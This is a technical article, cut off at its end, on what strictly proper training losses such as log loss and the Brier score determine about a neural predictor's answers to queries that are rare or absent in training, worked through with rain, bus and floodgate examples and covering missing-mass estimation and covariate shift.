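# What a strictly proper training objective determines about queries outside the training distribution

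## Queries, losses and the network that approximates a posterior

A conditional predictor is a program that takes a question, together with the evidence the question assumes, and returns a probability for each possible answer. Many are now neural networks trained on large numbers of examples. Engineers usually train them with a strictly proper objective, which is a penalty whose average for any one question is lowest only when the stated probabilities are correct. The penalty applies only to questions that come up in training, but people also ask the finished network other questions, and it is a separate matter whether the objective determines its answers to those.

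### The rain example

Suppose a network forecasts rain for one town. Each morning an observer reports clear, overcast or fog, and the network returns the probability that it will rain that day. Its training examples come from a simulation of the town's weather, but a cleaning script has deleted every foggy morning, so fog never occurs in training even though it is an ordinary report.

A query, x, is an input to the network: a question together with the evidence or conditions it assumes. The question in the example is always whether it will rain, so the three reports make three queries. The trained network is the predictor, and Q(y|x) denotes the probability it returns for answer y to query x. (Usage varies a little. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, define a query by the unknown variables to infer, the known variables, and the values of the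 known ones.)

The answer that training aims at is the target posterior, P(y|x). It comes from Bayes' rule, which turns a probability held before some evidence into a probability held after it:

P(rain | report) = P(rain) × P(report | rain) / P(report)

Suppose it rains on 40% of days, and the observer reports overcast on 70% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Then 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 of all days are rainy and reported overcast, and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 are dry and reported overcast, for a total of 0.40. An overcast report therefore raises the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7. The same arithmetic works for the other two reports.

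| Report | Share of rainy days | Share of dry days | Share of all days | Probability of rain given the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Overcast | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Fog | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

This calculation does not depend on which examples the network trains on, so fog has a target of 0.25 even though the cleaning script has removed it from training.

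The rates in the table stand for the result of a full Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior over worlds and a dataset. A "world" is a complete account of how the town's weather works, and the dataset here is a log of past days. Each account starts with some prior weight. Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by the probability that the account gave to the logged weather, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a question-answering AI system called Scientist AI, describes a prior that shrinks exponentially with the length of an account. The paper defines the answer to a query as the average of all the accounts' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

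The target posterior can still be mistaken if the data are too few or the prior is bad, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later safety argument for the same system. They distinguish the posterior from the unknown distribution that generates the data. If the town's log happens to cover an unusually wet decade, 0.7 may be too high as a forecast, but it is still the number the network should return.

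### Scoring a single probability

Log loss is the most common penalty. If a forecaster gives probability q to the outcome that occurs, the loss is −ln q, which is large for confident mistakes. For example, a forecast of 0.9 for rain has a loss of 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it stays dry.

Now take the overcast query, whose target is 0.7, and let q be the stated probability of rain. Rain comes with probability 0.7 and costs −ln q. A dry day comes with probability 0.3 and costs −ln(1 − q). The expected loss is

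L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, so q = 0.7. The slope is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so the curve has its only minimum there. The expected loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.632 at 0.6, 0.611 at 0.7, 0.639 at 0.8 and 0.765 at 0.9.

The 0.611 that remains at the best forecast is the entropy of the target. It reflects the uncertainty that the report leaves about the weather, and no forecast can remove it. Whatever a forecaster pays above it is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) from the target P to the answer Q:

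KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y|x) ln [P(y|x) / Q(y|x)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. For a forecast of 0.9 it is 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154. KL divergence is never negative, and a short argument shows why. The logarithm satisfies ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = Q(y|x)/P(y|x) for each answer that has positive target probability, multiply by P(y|x) and add up: the negative of the divergence comes out at no more than the total of Q minus the total of P, and so at no more than zero. Equality requires Q and P to agree on every answer. The check at 0.7 was therefore no accident of the number chosen.

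Log loss is one example of a scoring rule, a penalty that depends on the stated probabilities and the outcome. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call a scoring rule proper if stating the target minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if nothing else does. The Brier score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability of rain and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), so stating q when the target is p raises the expected penalty by (p − q)² above its minimum.

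Two other penalties are not strictly proper. If the penalty is the plain gap between forecast and outcome rather than the squared gap, the expected penalty on an overcast day is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the best forecast is certain rain, and the rule is not proper at all. If the penalty is instead one point whenever the forecast lands on the wrong side of one half, every forecast above 0.5 has the same expected penalty, 0.3. The correct 0.7 is among the best forecasts, but so is 0.99, which makes this rule proper without being strictly proper. A training objective like this second penalty would not determine the answer even to a query that came up every day.

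(Signs differ between authors. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximize, whereas most recent work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), minimizes them as losses. The mathematics is the same.)

### One network for many queries

With three reports and one unknown, the targets are easy to work out by hand. Realistic questions are harder because they leave most of the relevant facts unstated. *Superintelligent Agents* illustrates this with wet grass. The probability that grass is wet given rain is easy to state, but the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over everything else that might have wetted it, including snow, sleet and a sprinkler, in all their combinations. Thirty unstated yes-or-no facts give more than a billion combinations. When the unknowns are continuous,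 the sum becomes an integral, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) notes that this integral is often intractable for non-trivial models.

Statisticians have long handled this difficulty with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes a long random walk through the possible explanations and visits each roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. But every new query needs a new walk. Gershman and Goodman call such methods memoryless because answering the same query twice takes as much work as answering two different ones.

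Amortized inference does most of its computation in advance. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, describe this upfront computation as a way to answer a wide range of queries quickly. In the neural form, an engineer trains one network on many examples, and the network then answers each query in a single pass.

The training examples can be produced without computing a posterior. A simulator draws a state of the world, such as a rainy day, and then evidence which that state would produce, such as an overcast report. The network receives the report, returns a probability of rain, and incurs the log loss for the simulated day's actual weather. About 7,000 of 10,000 simulated overcast mornings will be rainy, so the single forecast with the lowest average log loss over those mornings is about 0.7, the rainy fraction. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the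 network's answer towards the posterior, although no training example contains the number 0.7. Kucharský and colleagues state that, in general, the network's answer tends to the posterior as the number of simulated pairs grows, provided that the network is flexible enough and the scoring rule is strictly proper.

Huang, Lee and He (2026), in *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, trained a network to determine how much a small clinical study should rely on data from an earlier or external one. The network took about 8 milliseconds per dataset and was roughly a thousand times faster than the MCMC methods they compared it with. They note that the approximation is "valid only over the support of the training simulator". For a discrete distribution, the support is the set of queries with positive probability, so in the rain example it contains clear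 and overcast but not fog.

This restriction is easy to overlook because a network returns a number for any input of the right format. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) defines an amortized algorithm as one that, once run, permits inference for any observation without heavy computation. This definition doesn't guarantee accuracy, and Kucharský and colleagues warn that networks can behave unpredictably when the observed data fall outside the training distribution. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, likewise report that accuracy and stability degrade once the data-generating process departs from training conditions. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* counts testing on fresh simulated cases as the most important advantage of amortized methods, but such testing does not help with fog if the test cases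 pass through the same cleaning script.

### Four distributions

Much confusion about what training guarantees comes from running together four distributions that a Bayesian predictor involves.

| Distribution | What it covers | In the rain example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over worlds | Possible accounts of how the world works, before any data | Starting weights on rival accounts of the town's climate |
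| Observed data | Facts on record | Frequencies in the log of past days |
| Training query distribution, π | Queries that training draws | Clear 52%, overcast 48%, fog 0% |
| Deployment query distribution, λ | Queries that users send | Clear 44%, overcast 40%, fog 16% |

The prior and the data together determine the target posterior. The training query distribution determines how heavily the training loss weights an error on each query. The query weight π(x) is the probability that a training draw is query x. The deployment query distribution determines which errors users will encounter.

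In the standard recipe, the simulator draws worlds from the prior and then reports from those worlds, so each report appears in training as often as the prior implies. Even then, the prior used for the simulations may differ from the analyst's, which is why *PriorGuide* (2025) calls the one used for simulations the training prior. In the town's case, the cleaning script makes the training frequencies differ from those the prior implies. Fog makes up 16% of simulated mornings before the script runs and none afterwards, and the remaining 84% splits into the shares that the table gives for π.

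The observed data are also separate from the training queries. The log of past days may well describe hundreds of foggy mornings, and more such records would make 0.25 a better-founded target for fog, but they would not add any fog queries to training.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the posterior for a query has a definite value whenever the prior gives positive probability to the query's condition together with the dataset. If the prior rules the condition out altogether, Bayes' rule divides by zero, so the posterior is undefined and no amount of training could help. Queries about fog do have a definite posterior, and users will ask them on about one morning in six, but training never penalizes the network for answering them wrongly.

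π and λ often differ in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that models usually work much worse whenever deployment conditions change. That observation is about how networks tend to behave, and it leaves open what the training objective determines.

Strict propriety makes the best answer to each individual query unique. But a network answers every query with one shared set of weights, and training minimizes its average loss over queries drawn from π, so the best network might not be unique. The Scientist AI proposal relies on it being unique. *Superintelligent Agents* argues that, at the optimum of training, each query has a single correct probability, so the system cannot choose a different answer in order to influence the world. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues likewise requires the posterior to be the training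 objective's only minimizer across a fixed family of queries.

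## A table of questions in which one is never asked

For a finite list of queries, whether the target posterior is the only minimizer depends on which queries training can draw. Minimizing the average loss requires answering with the target posterior at every query with positive weight, but the answer at a query with zero weight has no effect on that loss.

### The average loss, query by query

A training example consists of a query x, which comes up with probability π(x), and an outcome y, which then occurs with probability P(y|x). The predictor's loss on that example is −ln Q(y|x), so its average loss over training is

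L(Q) = Σₓ π(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) [−ln Q(y|x)]

As in the rain example, the simulated outcomes for each query follow the target posterior. A script that deletes all mornings with a particular report changes π but not the outcomes for the other reports.

Now write −ln Q(y|x) as −ln P(y|x) + ln [P(y|x)/Q(y|x)]. Averaged over the outcomes of one query, the first term is the entropy of the target, H, and the other is the KL divergence. Therefore

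L(Q) = Σₓ π(x) [H(P(·|x)) + KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x))]

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) derives this formula for prior-data fitted networks. Such a network takes a whole dataset and a new case as its query, and returns a prediction for the new case in a single pass. Engineers train it on synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior.

In this formula, the entropies do not depend on Q, and neither the weights nor the divergences can be negative, so L(Q) is never lower than Σₓ π(x)H(P(·|x)). It reaches that value exactly when every product π(x) × KL is zero. The product is zero for any Q where π(x) is zero, but where π(x) is positive the divergence must be zero, so Q must equal P. The minimizers are therefore all the predictors that match P at every query of positive weight, whatever they answer elsewhere. The excess loss, the average loss minus its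 minimum, is the weighted sum of the divergences.

If Q gives probability zero to an outcome that can occur, the divergence is infinite, and at a query with zero weight the product of weight and divergence is zero times infinity. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (Waggoner, 2021) sets out the arithmetic for scoring rules with infinite values and takes this product to be zero. That convention fits training, because a query that never comes up adds no penalty, even if the predictor gives probability one to a false answer.

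### Four yes-or-no queries

Suppose a second network in the town predicts whether the bus will be late, given the weather. Its training examples cover snow, rain and sun, but not fog.

| Weather | Query weight | Target probability of a late bus | Entropy | Weight × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.163 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.208 |
| Sun | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
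| Fog | 0 | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.471 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), the lowest average loss any predictor can reach. A predictor reaches it by answering 0.9 for snow, 0.5 for rain and 0.2 for sun. Its answer for fog can be 0.7, 0.01 or any other probability.

One predictor answers 0.01 for fog and is right about everything else, so its average loss is 0.471. Another is right about fog, snow and rain but answers 0.3 for sun instead of 0.2. Its divergence at sun is 0.026, which adds 0.2 × 0.026 = 0.005 to the average and brings it to 0.476. An engineer who picks the predictor with the lower training loss will pick the one that is badly wrong about fog. If a passenger then asks about fog, its expected log loss is 3.23, against 0.61 for the correct answer.

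Gradient descent, the usual training method, has the same blind spot. It repeatedly moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose each answer has a parameter z of its own, and the predictor converts z to a probability with q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If p is the target, the slope of the average loss with respect to z is

∂L/∂z = π(x)(q − p)

All four answers start at 0.5. The slope is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.20 for snow and 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.06 for sun, so training raises the snow answer and lowers the sun answer. The slope for rain is zero because the answer is already correct. If something pushed it to 0.6, the slope would be 0.03 and training would lower it back to 0.5. The fog question is never asked, so its slope is zero at every answer, and its answer stays at 0.5 however long training lasts.

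Most networks share parameters across answers, so training on snow and rain also changes the answer for fog. But the loss still contains no information about the fog target of 0.7.

### Changing the penalty

A different penalty still leaves the prediction for fog unconstrained. Under the Brier score, the excess loss is Σₓ π(x)(p − q)², and fog again has weight zero. The same holds for reverse KL, Σᵧ Q(y|x) ln [Q(y|x)/P(y|x)], which averages over the predictor's probabilities instead of the target's. Reverse KL is also zero only when the two distributions agree, but computing it requires some access to the target, not only sampled outcomes.

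| Predictor | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score | Average reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 for fog, otherwise correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 for sun, otherwise correct | 0.0051 | 0.0020 | 0.0056 |

For any strictly proper penalty, the expected penalty on one query is its minimum plus a discrepancy that is zero only at the target. Training multiplies this discrepancy by π(x) and sums over the queries. If a query is never asked, π(x) is zero, so its discrepancy contributes nothing to the sum, whatever the model predicts there.

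Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state the result as a theorem with its converse. If a scoring rule is strictly proper, a family of forecasts minimizes the average score only if it equals the true conditional distribution for almost every query x, meaning all x outside a set of probability zero. Conversely, any rule with this property for every joint distribution of queries and outcomes must be strictly proper. Choosing a different per-query loss therefore cannot extend the guarantee beyond almost every x.

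A sum of strictly proper penalties can also lose strictness when each penalty scores a separate part of a joint forecast. Dawid and Musio observe that such a sum is strictly proper if the parts together determine the whole forecast. Penalties on the probability of rain and the probability of wind, for example, determine those two probabilities but not the probability of rain and wind together.

The gap also has a counterpart in the theory of betting. Bruno de Finetti treated a conditional forecast as the fair price of a bet that is cancelled if the condition fails. A forecaster's prices are coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts*, point out that coherence places no restriction on the conditional forecast when the forecaster gives the condition probability zero. The same is true of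 de Finetti's other version of coherence, which uses Brier penalties instead of bets. They prefer that any such restriction be adopted as an explicit extra assumption. The zero in their result is the forecaster's own probability for the condition, whereas in the bus table it is only fog's share of training, so fog still has a definite target.

### Outcomes that never occur

Training data can lack a query, or lack an outcome of a query that does appear. The support over queries is the set of x with π(x) > 0, and the support over answers to a given query x is the set of y with P(y|x) > 0. An outcome outside the support over answers causes no difficulty for log loss.

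Suppose the network assigns probabilities to on time, late and cancelled, and the operator never cancels a bus in sunny weather. The targets for sun are then 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A predictor that gives 0.05 to a cancellation has 0.95 left for the other two outcomes, say 0.76 and 0.19. Its divergence from the target is −ln 0.95 = 0.051, so the average loss falls if it moves that 0.05 back to the outcomes that occur. Training therefore drives the probability of a cancellation in sun towards zero, even though no sunny example shows one.

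This works even though log loss depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, as Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) note in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*. Log loss affects the probabilities of the other outcomes indirectly, because the probabilities for one query must add up to one. No such rule connects different queries, so a predictor can raise its answer for fog from 0.01 to 0.99 without changing its answers for snow.

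When outcomes lie on a continuous scale, such as minutes of delay, a forecast is a density, and probabilities are areas under its curve. Parry and colleagues caution that a density is itself defined only almost everywhere. This is harmless, because changing the density at exactly four minutes leaves every area the same. Changing the answer to a query, however, changes the probabilities given to anyone who asks it.

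### What the proof assumes

The proof was short because it relied on three premises: the predictor could give any combination of answers, including the correct one; training reached the exact minimum; and the loss was the true average over π, which in practice would take infinitely many examples. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) splits the excess loss of a trained network into three errors, each corresponding to the failure of one premise.

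Approximation error is the excess loss that remains at the best setting of the network's parameters. If the bus network had to give the same answer for snow and rain, its best choice would be their weighted average, 0.75, and its lowest average loss would be 0.550 instead of 0.471. Estimation error comes from finite data. Among 1,000 examples, about 300 are rainy, and the share of late buses in those 300 will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.03. A network that minimizes the loss on the sample outputs that share. Optimization error is the excess loss that remains when training stops short of the minimum on the sample.

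Hülskamp and colleagues trained networks to make predictions from tables of data, using increasing numbers of synthetic datasets. Estimation error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of datasets. The rate at which independently trained networks chose different classes for the same case largely levelled off beyond about 10,000 datasets. From there to the largest training runs, it fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. The researchers considered the remaining disagreement consistent with optimization error, perhaps combined with some approximation error. Real networks therefore only approximate the target, even where training constrains them.

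All three errors are averages over the training distribution, so the answer for fog would be undetermined even if all three were zero. Hülskamp and colleagues state that the objective does not constrain the network outside the training support, where its answers depend on the architecture's inductive bias, its built-in tendency towards some patterns over others. They add that a network can do better there than its prior would suggest, so an unconstrained answer need not be bad.

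Reweighting the examples cannot constrain the answer for fog. Suppose passengers ask about the four kinds of weather equally often. An engineer can reweight the snow, rain and sun examples until those three kinds count equally, but there are no fog examples to reweight, so fog's share of the total stays at zero instead of a quarter. A predictor that has zero excess loss in training but answers 0.01 for fog then has an average excess loss of 0.25 × 2.616 = 0.654 in use.

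Müller and colleagues explicitly state the premise about the range of possible answers. They show that if some setting of the network reproduces the posterior, the optimum equals the posterior wherever the posterior is defined. This is consistent with the bus table because they draw their training queries from the same prior that defines the posterior, so a dataset that the prior cannot produce has neither a posterior nor any training examples. The two conditions separate when a cleaning script deletes fog from the training data, because fog then has a posterior but no training examples.

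### Queries on a continuous scale

Many queries contain a measurement, such as a barometer reading. If the readings in training are spread evenly between 980 and 1030 hectopascals, any exact reading has probability zero. The sum over queries becomes an integral, and no single query meets the condition of having positive weight.

The relevant textbook result is the disintegration theorem, of which Hirata (2023), in *Disintegration Theorem*, gives a computer-checked version. It starts from a joint distribution of queries and outcomes. Under mild conditions, there is a family of conditional distributions κₓ, one for each query x, such that for any set A of queries and any set B of outcomes

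Pr(x in A and y in B) = ∫_A κₓ(B) π(dx)

The integral averages κₓ(B), the conditional probability of B given x, over the queries x in A. Mathematicians call the family κₓ a regular conditional distribution, and the theorem makes it unique except on a set of queries with probability zero. Chang and Pollard (1997) describe the same limitation in Kolmogorov's theory, which determines a conditional expectation only up to changes on a set of probability zero.

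Log loss has the same limit. A predictor that gives the target at every reading except exactly 1000, where it answers 0.99, still has the minimum average loss, because a single point contributes nothing to the integral. So "unique minimizer" has a qualified meaning in this literature. Hülskamp and colleagues call the posterior the unique minimizer in their main proposition, and their proof makes clear that it is unique up to sets of probability zero.

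The reading of 1000 is still in the support. The support of a continuous distribution is the smallest closed set with probability one, and a point belongs to it if every interval around the point has positive probability. Readings within half a hectopascal of 1000 have probability 0.02, and a narrower interval has a smaller but still positive probability. Removing 1000 from the support leaves a set that still has probability one, but this set is not closed, and its closure includes 1000.

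If the simulator never produced readings between 1000 and 1010, that interval would lie outside the support, and a loss-minimizing predictor could answer anything there. Inside the support, the predictor cannot be wrong throughout any interval, however short, but it can be wrong at isolated points. For example, a predictor that is wrong at every whole-number reading and correct everywhere else still minimizes the training loss. If the town's barometer displays only whole numbers, every answer the predictor's users receive is wrong. If the targets vary continuously with the reading, requiring the answers to do so too would exclude this predictor, but strict propriety does not impose that requirement.

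The distinction is less sharp on a computer, which stores only finitely many numbers. At ordinary precision, each barometer reading that the simulator can produce has a weight of roughly one in a million instead of zero. The theorem for finite lists then applies, and only the correct answer at 1000 minimizes the average loss. But the slope that moves the answer towards the correct one, π(x)(q − p), is no larger than about one in a million.

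## Questions that training asks very rarely

A query with positive weight has only one loss-minimizing answer, but real training stops short of the minimum. The less often the query comes up, the further its answer can then be from the target.

### What a small excess loss guarantees

Let ε be the excess loss of a trained predictor, the sum of π(x) × KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x)) over all queries. No term is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For any query x of positive weight, π(x) × KL is therefore at most ε, and dividing by the weight gives

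KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x)) ≤ ε/π(x)

This bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions. If a predictor is right about everything except x, all of its excess loss comes from x, and the two sides of the bound are equal.

Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into an error in probability. If the KL divergence between two distributions is D, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). For any set A of answers, then,

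|P(A|x) − Q(A|x)| ≤ √(ε/(2π(x)))

With an excess loss of 0.001 nats, the two bounds come out as follows.

| Query weight | Largest possible divergence (nats) | Limit on the error in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.0005 | 2 | 1 (no limit) |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | no limit |

Two probabilities can differ by at most one, so the Pinsker bound rules out nothing once the weight falls to ε/2. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e⁻ᴰ), stays below one for any finite divergence D, but at 10 nats it still allows an error of 0.99998. Formally, the bound on the divergence itself always rules something out, because the bound is finite and a divergence can be infinite.

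The same argument works for a group of queries. If the group has total weight w, the average divergence within it is at most ε/w. A thousand queries about floods might each have a weight of one in 100,000 and together make up 1% of training. An excess loss of 0.001 then limits their average divergence to 0.1 nats, although one of the thousand answers could still be badly wrong.

### A query about harm

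Suppose the town council uses a predictor to decide whether it can safely open the floodgates. One query describes tonight's river level and asks whether opening the gates will flood the campsite downstream. The true probability, which is also the target posterior, is 0.2. The predictor answers 0.001, and the query has a weight of one in a million. Its divergence is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.001) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.999) = 1.060 − 0.178 = 0.88 nats

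and its contribution to the average loss is 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ nats. If the council opens the gates whenever the stated risk is below 1%, it will open them tonight and run a one-in-five risk of flooding the campsite. In terms of average loss, this error matters less than answering 0.501 instead of 0.5 to a query that makes up half of training, which costs 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

The slope of the average loss is correspondingly small for the flood query, at 10⁻⁶ × (0.001 − 0.2), or about −2 × 10⁻⁷, whereas the snow query in the bus example began with a slope of −0.20. In practice engineers update a network on small batches of examples, so the flood answer receives a full-sized correction about once in a million examples instead of a steady tiny one. A test set of 100,000 examples drawn from π is also unlikely to expose the error, because it has only about a 10% chance of including the flood query.

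### Log loss and the Brier score at low weight

The choice of penalty affects a query with low weight, though it made no difference to one with zero weight. The table shows the penalty for various wrong answers to the flood query, first at the query itself and then averaged over training.

| Answer (target 0.2) | Excess log loss | On average | Excess Brier score | On average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
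| 0.001 | 0.88 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0396 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.26 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0400 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 45.6 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0400 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.0400 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose one training query in a million asks about a flood whose true probability is 0.2, and a predictor answers q. The Brier loss on a single forecast is at most 1, and the expected excess loss on this query is (0.2 − q)², which is at most 0.04 when q is too low. The predictor can therefore give the flood probability zero and raise its average loss by only 4 × 10⁻⁸. Under log loss, the same answer makes the average loss infinite, so any predictor with a finite average loss gives the flood some positive probability. But an average excess log loss of 0.001 still allows an answer of about 10⁻²¹⁷³, far below the smallest positive number that a computer can store in its usual formats.

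Dawid and Musio show that, under mild conditions, a contaminated observation can have only a limited influence on an estimate that minimizes the Brier score, whose penalty is bounded. Maximum-likelihood estimates, which minimize log loss, typically lack this protection.

The infinite penalty for an answer of zero also depends on averaging over the true distribution of outcomes. On a finite sample, zero can be the best answer. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no outcome where "yes" has a small probability p. If the sample contains 1/p examples or fewer, there is a substantial chance that every one of them is a "no". The best fit to the sample then gives "yes" a probability of exactly zero, and the true distribution's divergence from that fit is infinite. Likewise, if the flood query comes up three times in training, there is a 0.8³ ≈ 51% chance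 that none of the three simulated openings floods the campsite, which makes zero the best fit.

If the average divergence is ε, a model can understate the probability of what happens by a factor of N or more in at most a share ε/ln(N/e) of cases. In the flood example N is 200, so an average divergence of 0.001 allows a share of up to 0.02%. Nights on which the flood query comes up and the campsite floods make up only 0.00002% of training draws, so the bound does not rule out an error this large on every one of them. The share can also grow while the average divergence falls, as sometimes happened during training in an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, where the divergence fell steadily.

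### Queries that the sample misses

A query of positive weight may never come up in a finite training run. For the flood query, the chance that a million independent draws all miss it is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

If a query x has a small weight π(x), the chance of never seeing it in n draws is about e^(−nπ(x)), so the engineer needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing the flood query at least once.

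Many queries may be in this position, and their total weight is known as the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses* traces the problem of estimating it to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes their estimate as the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

A short calculation shows why this works. The probability that query x comes up exactly once in n draws is nπ(x)(1 − π(x))ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all queries gives the expected number that appear once, and dividing by n leaves

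Σₓ π(x)(1 − π(x))ⁿ⁻¹

The factor (1 − π(x))ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that none of n − 1 draws is x, so the sum equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. When n is large, this is nearly the same as the expected missing mass after n draws.

*Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator* gives the general formula. The estimated total weight of the queries seen k times is (k + 1) times the number of queries seen k + 1 times, divided by n. Suppose 100 training draws produce these counts:

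| Times seen | Distinct queries | Share of the 100 draws | Good–Turing estimate of their total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | unknown | 0 | 0.12 |
| Once | 12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Twice | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Three times or more | 5 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Twelve queries appear once, so the estimated total weight of unseen queries is 12/100. Five appear twice, so the estimate for queries seen once is 2 × 5/100. Two of the queries in the last row appear exactly three times, so the estimate for queries seen twice is 3 × 2/100. The sample frequencies would give unseen queries no weight, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against that assumption.

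The estimate is accurate in absolute terms. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, which means a typical error of about 0.08 for the table above and 0.0008 for a million draws. But *Concentration inequalities* cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no estimator is consistent in relative terms for every distribution. An error of 0.0008 is nearly 800 times the weight of the flood query, so we can infer little about any one rare query from an estimated missing mass near zero.

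The Good–Turing estimate gives no information about zero-weight queries, because they add nothing to the missing mass. After a thousand draws, snow, rain and sun will each have appeared hundreds of times in the bus network's training data. No query will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate will be zero. This is the correct missing mass even though fog is absent, because fog has zero weight.

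Even if every possible query has a positive weight, at most 1/δ queries can have a weight of δ or more, because the weights add up to one. If the queries are texts of 100 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ of them. A language model normally gives each of these texts a positive probability, so sampling training queries from the model gives full support over them. Yet at most a trillion of them can have a weight of 10⁻¹² or more. For all the others, the upper bound on the divergence is over a million nats, even when the excess loss is only one millionth of a nat. If the network answers those queries well, that is because what it learned from other texts carries over.

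### From training queries to deployment queries

The average over training is not the average that users experience. Suppose, however, that no query is more than C times as common in deployment as in training, so that λ(x) ≤ Cπ(x) for every x. Then

Σₓ λ(x) KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x)) ≤ C Σₓ π(x) KL(P(·|x) ‖ Q(·|x)) = Cε

and the average divergence in deployment is at most C times the excess loss in training. Sun makes up 20% of the bus network's training queries. If passengers in spring ask about 10% snow, 30% rain and 60% sun, the largest ratio is 3, for sun. The predictor that answers 0.3 for sun instead of 0.2 has an excess loss of 0.0051 in training and 0.0154 in spring, which is exactly the factor of 3 that the bound allows.

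Statisticians call this covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct answer to each input the same. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographics although symptoms relate to diagnoses in the same way. They point out that much of the theory assumes either that the density ratio λ(x)/π(x) is bounded or that the analyst knows it exactly, and that both assumptions often fail in practice. The ratio can be unbounded even when training covers every input. If training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the deployment density is −ln x, the ratio rises to infinity as x approaches 0.

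A large finite ratio still gives a weak bound. If one deployment query in a thousand is the flood query, C is at least 1,000, so with an excess loss of 0.001 the bound on average divergence is no tighter than 1 nat. If λ puts weight on a query that has zero weight in training, there is no bound at all. For fog in the rain example, no finite C satisfies 0.16 ≤ C × 0.

Mixing deployment queries into training restores a finite bound. If a share α of training queries comes from λ, the new training distribution gives every query probability at least αλ(x), so C is at most 1/α. Liu and colleagues use such a mixture as a step in estimating density ratios, but the same arithmetic applies to a training set. Taking a tenth of the rain network's training queries from deployment would raise fog's share from zero to 1.6% and limit C to 10. The engineer would need a sample of the queries users will ask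 and a simulator that can supply their outcomes. The limit of 10 would no longer hold if users later began asking different queries.

### Reweighting rare queries

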